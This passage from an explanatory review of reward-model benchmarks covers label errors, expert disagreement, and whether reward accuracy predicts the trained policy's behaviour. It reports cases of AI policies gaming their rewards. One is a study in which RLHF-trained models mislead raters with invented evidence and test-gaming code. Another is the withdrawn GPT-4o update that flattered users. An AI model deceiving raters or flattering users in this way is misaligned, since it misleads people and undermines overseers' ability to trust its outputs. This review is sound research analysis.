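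The 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 agreed with 78% of the flagged labels on preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for the other reward models. It showed no such tendency on factual multiple-choice questions.

Land and Bikel leave two main explanations open. The training data may have accidentally included benchmark items, or the developers may have tuned the model or its data too closely to public benchmarks. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the developers collected 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources, which makes accidental overlap plausible. They chose among model versions by accuracy on their own human-checked pairs, which is some evidence against deliberate tuning, though data inspired by public benchmarks could still have entered the collection. The developers have not released the training data, so Land and Bikel could not check for overlap.

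They also acknowledge that a model can share a benchmark's labelling rule for other reasons. RM-Bench supplies about 70% of the flagged preference items. A reward model that ignored length and formatting and penalised every factual error would match many of the disputed chat labels without having seen them. That rule would not lead it to prefer broken code. The 78% figure combines all the preference benchmarks, so it can't show which kind of item was responsible.

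The direct effect on the model's scores is small. About a tenth of the *RewardBench 2* items in the audit have flagged labels, so an extra 40 points of agreement on them would add about four points overall. But if the model learned wrong labels from the benchmark, it probably learned many of the correct ones too, and its score could be inflated by much more. Newer tests help check for this. On the Chinese law pairs, the Llama version lost the lead it had over the Qwen version on RM-Bench.

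### A recheck by people

A smaller check gave a more favourable result for the original RewardBench. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, sampled 50 of the pairs that their ten best reward models most often got wrong. Senior PhD students in language processing judged each pair again, three per pair, and their majority choice agreed with the benchmark 98% of the time.

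This is encouraging, because wrong labels should be common among the items that good models get wrong. Three facts reduce the apparent conflict with Land and Bikel's audit. They flagged only about 3% of RewardBench items, a far smaller share than in RM-Bench chat. One disagreement in a sample of 50 is also compatible with a true error rate of up to about 11%. Finally, the models that Ahrabian and colleagues used had at most about 10 billion parameters, so many of the models' errors were probably on items that were too hard for them, whereas Land and Bikel looked for items on which stronger models did worse.

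### Disputed crowd labels

Crowd labels can be wrong too, although it is harder to say what makes a preference an error. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) flagged 450 of the 8,552 pairs in the HH-RLHF test set and had three language models review the labels. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 191 of them wrong. At least two of the models agreed on 118, and all three agreed on 38. In 49 of the 191 cases, Gemini did not prefer either answer. The paper counts these labels as errors, although they may accurately record what the crowdworkers preferred.

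A reward model's accuracy is a poor measure of how many of its training labels are wrong. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), randomly swapping 10% of the HH-RLHF training labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, as one would expect if random errors cancel out. Swapping half the labels, which left no information about preferences, raised the correlation between a reward model's scores and answer length from 0.16 to 0.39, so a reward model can favour long answers even when its labels don't.

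### When experts disagree

Where no answer key exists, the gold label is often an expert's opinion, and another expert may disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI answers to invented messages about mental health. After practising with the rating scales together for 90 minutes, each psychiatrist independently rated every answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as correctness and empathy.

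The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC:

ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between raters + remaining variance)

The ICC is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers. Researchers commonly treat values below 0.40 as poor. The psychiatrists' ICCs ranged from 0.295 for active listening down to 0.087 for boundaries, which concerns how clearly an answer states the limits of an AI system.

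Averaging more ratings improves reliability, but slowly. The average of k raters has a reliability of k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC). If further psychiatrists disagreed in the same way, it would take eight psychiatrists in total for active listening and 32 for boundaries to reach 0.75, the usual threshold for excellent reliability.

Interviews showed that the psychiatrists disagreed about boundaries on principle. One gave a high rating only if the answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, and so gave 92% of the answers a 2. Another was satisfied if the answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The stricter psychiatrist gave a 2 to 96% of the answers that this one gave a 4. Averaging those two ratings gives a 3, which matches neither psychiatrist's view.

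The low ICCs overstate the problem for reward models in one respect. This version of the ICC counts it as disagreement when one rater is consistently stricter than another, but that doesn't affect which of two answers each rater prefers. If one psychiatrist rates a pair 5 and 4 and another rates it 3 and 2, both prefer the first answer. The ICC also falls when the answers are similar in quality. Average disagreement was modest, ranging from 0.46 points for answers about ADHD to about 0.60 for those about suicidal thoughts or hallucinations.

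The harm ratings also don't fit neatly with the researchers' account. The researchers say the strictest psychiatrist found the answers more harmful than the others did, with average scores above 4.7 on both harm scales. But they also say that 5 is the best score on every scale. If so, this psychiatrist found the answers safer than the others did. The disagreement about boundaries doesn't depend on which end of the harm scales is best.

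*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether AI answers met specific criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, but differences in individual strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. Rewriting unclear questions could therefore remove some disagreement, though missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation.

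Borgohain and Mariathas attribute most of the remaining variation to disagreement over particular cases, but that variation also includes real differences between answers that met a criterion and those that didn't. Their figures imply a reliability of roughly 0.39 for a single physician, which is higher than any of the psychiatrists' ICCs but still low for a gold standard.

### Experts who are hard to predict

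Experts can also disagree with their own earlier judgements. When Lin and colleagues asked experts to rescore business proposals after about three months, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. The sample may be as small as eight scores, since all the reported percentages are multiples of 12.5. Even so, the result is a reason to measure experts' consistency before attributing a model's disagreement with them to model error.

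Lin and colleagues adjusted a small Llama model to imitate each of nine experts, using a few examples and the expert's professional background. Adding the expert's stated criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine. The experts may not have been able to fully explain their standards, or they may have described standards they adopted after the original scoring.

The model matched experts' exact scores 36% of the time on technical validity and 4% on innovativeness. Lin and colleagues suggest that scoring innovativeness requires outside knowledge and value judgements that the proposal doesn't contain. But 4% is lower than random guessing would achieve on a ten-point scale, so the model probably also scored consistently too high or too low. Some of the difficulty came from the method rather than the experts, since fuller training raised accuracy for the least predictable expert from 2% to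 29%.

### How label problems bias the measured gap

A wrong gold label usually makes a good reward model look worse. If the model is truly right on a share t of pairs, and a share e of the labels is wrong for unrelated reasons, its measured accuracy is

g = t(1 − e) + (1 − t)e

With t at 90% and e at 5%, the model scores 86%. The bias is much larger on conflict pairs, because a wrong gold label creates a conflict whenever the crowd is right. Suppose the crowd is right on 80% of pairs and 5% of gold labels are wrong at random. The two labels then conflict on 23% of all pairs (the crowd is wrong on 19% and the gold label on 4%). A model that is always correct would therefore agree with the crowd on 17% of conflict pairs. If the crowd were right 95% of the time, half of the conflicts would come from wrong gold labels, and the same model would appear to have no preference for correctness.

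Wrong gold labels inflate a model's measured accuracy when the model makes the same mistakes. A reward model that has learned a benchmark's wrong labels is scored as correct when it repeats them. An LLM judge can gain a similar advantage when language models supplied the gold labels, because it may make the same errors.

Ambiguous items tend to make a reward model look like an approval predictor. Suppose 100 pairs include 18 true conflict pairs and 10 pairs of equally correct answers whose gold labels are effectively random. If raters consistently prefer the warmer answer in those 10 pairs, the gold label will contradict them in about five. A reward model that chose the correct answer when only one was correct, and the warmer answer otherwise, would then side with the crowd on about 5 of 23 apparent conflicts without making a factual mistake. Removing such pairs or allowing ties avoids the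 problem.

When experts disagree on principle, the choice of whose judgement becomes the gold label can bias the gap in either direction. For example, a reward model that favours explicit reminders that the user is talking to an AI would agree well with the psychiatrist who is strictest about boundaries and less well with the most lenient one. More labels from the same expert would make each score more precise without showing which expert is right. In such cases, scoring the model against each expert separately is more informative than scoring it against their average.

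## Which score predicts the behaviour of the trained model

Developers mostly care about a reward model's test scores because they want to predict how the policy trained with it will behave. Accuracy on crowd votes seems to predict users' approval of the policy slightly better than accuracy on checked answers does, though the evidence comes from only nine reward models. For best-of-N sampling, both scores predict performance well on tasks with right answers. For reinforcement learning, neither score helps much in predicting which of several decent reward models will work best, and whether the reward model suits the policy matters more.

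### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick and colleagues trained nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with a different reward model and otherwise identical settings. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the policy to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely and the rejected one less likely. The original Llama model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. The answer that the reward model scored highest became the preferred one, and the researchers picked the rejected one at random from the reward model's ranking.

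The nine policies then spent six days on Chatbot Arena in September 2024, alongside unmodified Llama models. Visitors cast 12,190 blind votes. The researchers converted the votes into Arena scores, which work like Elo ratings. They also calculated a version adjusted for style, by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A − w × d))

Here d is how much longer and more heavily formatted A's answer is than B's, and w is how strongly voters favour those features. The term accounts for the votes that style can explain, so r_A and r_B reflect the rest.

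| Reward model used in training | Arena score | Adjusted for style |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 1209 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 1203 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 1201 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 1197 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 | 1185 |
| None (unmodified Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) | 1178 | 1177 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 1171 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 1170 |
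| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 1170 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 1170 |

Each score has a margin of error of about ten points. The best policy would beat the unmodified model in about 55% of votes, and four of the nine reward models produced no improvement.

Frick and colleagues conclude that accuracy on crowd votes best predicts the Arena score, but its lead is small. In their published figures, the correlation with the Arena score is about 0.71 for accuracy on votes and 0.66 for average accuracy on checked answers. With nine models, the true correlation for votes could be anywhere between about 0.1 and 0.9. Both correlations also depend heavily on Athene-RM-70B, which had the highest accuracy on each half of the benchmark and was used to train the most popular policy. Without it, they fall to 0.55 and 0.44.

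Each score was also clearly wrong in some cases. OffsetBias ranked eighth of the nine reward models on votes, but the policy trained with it came fourth. InternLM2-20B-Reward was more accurate on checked answers than its smaller sibling, but its policy scored 31 points lower.

The design favours the crowd measure in two ways. The outcome was a crowd vote, cast on the same website as the votes in the benchmark, and 7,000 of the 8,000 training prompts also came from that website. A reward model that had learned Arena users' tastes, including any taste for long answers, would do well on the benchmark and train a policy that the same kind of user liked. The style adjustment removes part of this advantage. Frick and colleagues report that it slightly weakened the predictive power of crowd accuracy and left that of checked accuracy unchanged. In the published scores, the two correlations become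 nearly equal, at 0.66 and 0.64.

A reward model's results on its weakest categories of prompt predicted the trained model's Arena score better than its average did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest this is because a policy can exploit any weak area during training. Mathematics was the most predictive of the five checked tests. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the Arena score among these leading models.

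A policy trained with DPO has little opportunity to exploit the reward model, which scores only answers written before training starts. Reinforcement learning gives the policy more opportunity because it keeps writing new answers during training. Frick and colleagues therefore caution that their results may not hold for other training methods.

### Performance on tasks instead of votes

Malik and colleagues measured success by performance on tasks, which removes the crowd measure's advantage. For best-of-N sampling, they used each of 113 reward models to select one of 16 answers that the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT gave to each question. The questions came from seven tests covering subjects that included mathematics, code and factual knowledge. A reward model's average score on *RewardBench 2* correlated at 0.87 with its average on the seven tests, and the factuality part of the benchmark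 was the most predictive.

They also trained the same language model with each of 17 reward models, using the reinforcement learning algorithm proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and tested the resulting policies on nine tasks. They list each reward model's accuracy on both halves of PPE, so votes and checks can be compared directly. The table gives correlations calculated from their figures.

| Reward models included | Best-of-N: votes | Best-of-N: checks | PPO: votes | PPO: checks |
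|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Without three deliberately poor ones | 0.88 | 0.85 | −0.29 | −0.72 |
| Nine well matched to the policy | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.12 | −0.44 |

The first row looks impressive mainly because the researchers trained three reward models on flipped labels as a control. Any sensible test can distinguish these models from sound ones, but a developer has to choose among sound ones, so the other two rows are more relevant.

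For best-of-N sampling, accuracy on votes predicted the results at least as well as accuracy on checked answers. This is surprising, since most of the seven tests have right answers and two of them, MATH and IFEval, also supply questions for the checked half of PPE. It suggests that agreement with votes can predict more than popularity. But the two accuracies have a correlation of 0.63 across these reward models, so the data can't establish which predicts better.

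For PPO, neither score helped predict how well the trained policy performed. Among the nine well-matched reward models, accuracy on votes ranged from 59.5% to 63.5% and accuracy on checks from 57.5% to 61.6%, yet all nine policies averaged between 59.5 and 60.7 on the tasks, up from 54.1 before training. The policies differed so little that there was almost nothing to predict, and the correlations in the bottom row are probably noise.

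The negative correlations in the middle row come from five reward models that were poorly matched to the policy. Three started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which belongs to a different branch of the Llama family than the policy, and two were trained only on Skywork's preference data, whose prompts differed from those used in PPO training. One of the three Llama 3.1 models had the highest accuracy on checks (64.6%) and the best results in best-of-N sampling, but the policy trained with it scored only 54.5. The policy trained with the reward model that had the lowest check score of the nine (57.5%) scored 60.2.

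Malik and colleagues don't establish why a mismatch does so much damage. They tried a second setting for the penalty on drifting from the starting model, and the gap remained. They advise applying the recipe behind a high-scoring reward model to one's own policy, rather than using the finished reward model.

Other experiments also suggest that the choice of test questions matters a lot. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compares reward models' accuracy on *RewardBench 2* with their accuracy on prompts from the policy's own training set. Accuracy on *RewardBench 2* was much less predictive of the policy's improvement, and correlated negatively with it. The study measured improvement by another reward model's scores, so it doesn't show which accuracy figures predict correct answers.

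*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with a different reinforcement learning algorithm. Accuracy on the M-RewardBench benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the results, while accuracy on the CARE benchmark explained over 60%. Poor predictions from one benchmark therefore don't prove that reward model accuracy is useless.

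### Equal accuracy, different policies

Two reward models can have almost the same accuracy and still train very different policies. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, both of which write an assessment before choosing an answer. Their accuracies were within a point on three benchmarks, including *RewardBench 2* (87.9% and 88.5%) and the crowd votes from PPE (65.2% and 65.1%). The researchers used each model to train a Qwen3-8B policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of science, code and other skills, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

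Lai and colleagues looked for the cause in the written assessments. They had Gemini 3 Pro write or compile a reference explanation for each label, then judge whether the reward model's reasoning matched it. In one illustration, a user describes freezing during a presentation. The better answer is the more sympathetic one, but the reward model prefers it for its bullet points. The *R-Align* researchers call this spurious correctness and calculate its rate as

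spurious correctness = right choices with unsound reasoning / all right choices

On the crowd votes, the rate was 62.4% for RRM-32B and 36.9% for Qwen3-14B. On *RewardBench 2*, the rates were 36.7% and 20.1%. A reward model that prefers bullet points can score well on a fixed set of answers if the better ones happen to have them, but once training starts, the policy can add bullet points to any answer.

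This explanation fits the results, and the researchers report that soundness of reasoning predicts a policy's quality better than accuracy alone. But a written assessment may not reveal what determined the choice. The measure also favours reward models that reason like Gemini, which itself had by far the lowest rates, and it can't be applied to scalar reward models.

The amount of policy training can also change which reward model produces the better policy, so a single accuracy figure can't predict both a policy's peak and its later decline. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares two reward models that reason before grading, an original and a version with extra training as a grader. The policy trained with the improved version peaked at a gold rating of 803 but had dropped to 501 by step 460, when the policy trained with the original was at 542. In a separate experiment,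 the most accurate version of a grader did not train the best policy.

### Approval that rises without correctness

The experiments so far judge a policy by either people's votes or its performance on tasks. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used both and found that training increased people's approval without making the answers more correct.

One task was to answer a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for the choice. The other was to write a program, which counted as correct if it passed every unit test (an average of about 34 per program). For the questions, the researchers trained policies with two reward models, one based on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any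 program that passed the two easiest tests, to imitate raters, who typically wrote two or three simple tests. Passing the two easiest tests had a correlation of 0.59 with raters' verdicts, compared with 0.49 for passing every test.

Thirty-five people with experience of reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge each argument. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from before or after training. The last column of the table covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

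| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before and after (%) | Wrong answers accepted, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Arena reward model | 9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The raters put in at least as much effort after training as before, using the full three minutes on questions both times and spending slightly longer on programs. The arguments became more consistent, with more convincing invented evidence. The programs became harder to read but better at passing simple tests. One passed every test that a rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The rater rejected the clearer program from before training, which passed 58.3% of the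 official tests.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, correctness rose and raters' acceptance of wrong answers increased much less. This supports their view that the imperfect rewards caused the larger increase.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found serious problems in the code for that paper's question-answering experiments. The code cut passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to fewer than 500. According to GPT-4o, 86 to 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models were not given the passages, so they could judge only how plausible an argument sounded, and the policy had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

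Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the Arena-based reward, giving both models the full passage. They switched to a newer Llama policy and let it reason before answering. The policy's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the newer policy or the added reasoning also affected the result.

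*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether raters would accept more of the repaired policy's wrong answers. It also did not rerun the programming experiment. The code for that experiment cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but the critics would be "somewhat surprised" if such faults explained most of the effect there. In a reply printed in the paper, the original team stand by their claim, saying that cutting long inputs is common practice and that they withheld the passage to imitate raters with no time to read it.

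The original question-answering results are therefore weak evidence about ordinary training, where developers would normally supply the passage. They are more relevant to cases where raters can't check an answer. The repaired experiment shows that a reward based on crowd votes can accompany a large gain in correctness when the facts are available. In programming, where the dispute is less damaging, the reward matched raters' verdicts better than true correctness did, and training with it raised approval but not correctness.

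### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

A similar conflict arose in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. In late April 2025, the company released an update to the underlying model, GPT-4o, and began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

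The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, the new version generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they didn't specifically identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the model because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since said that it will block releases over such problems even when A/B tests look good, and that it is adding tests for sycophancy.

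The case shows that a model can do well with users and still have a serious fault, even at a company with several layers of testing. It doesn't show that agreement with experts would have predicted the fault. The testers were experienced model designers applying OpenAI's own standards for behaviour, not specialists checking facts, and OpenAI published no figures on how often its reward signals agreed with either group. Because the update combined several changes, the thumbs-up data may have been only part of the cause.

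OpenAI explained this release in detail because it went wrong. Judging how well testers' misgivings predict trouble would also require data on releases that testers doubted but that caused no problems, and on faults that no tester noticed.
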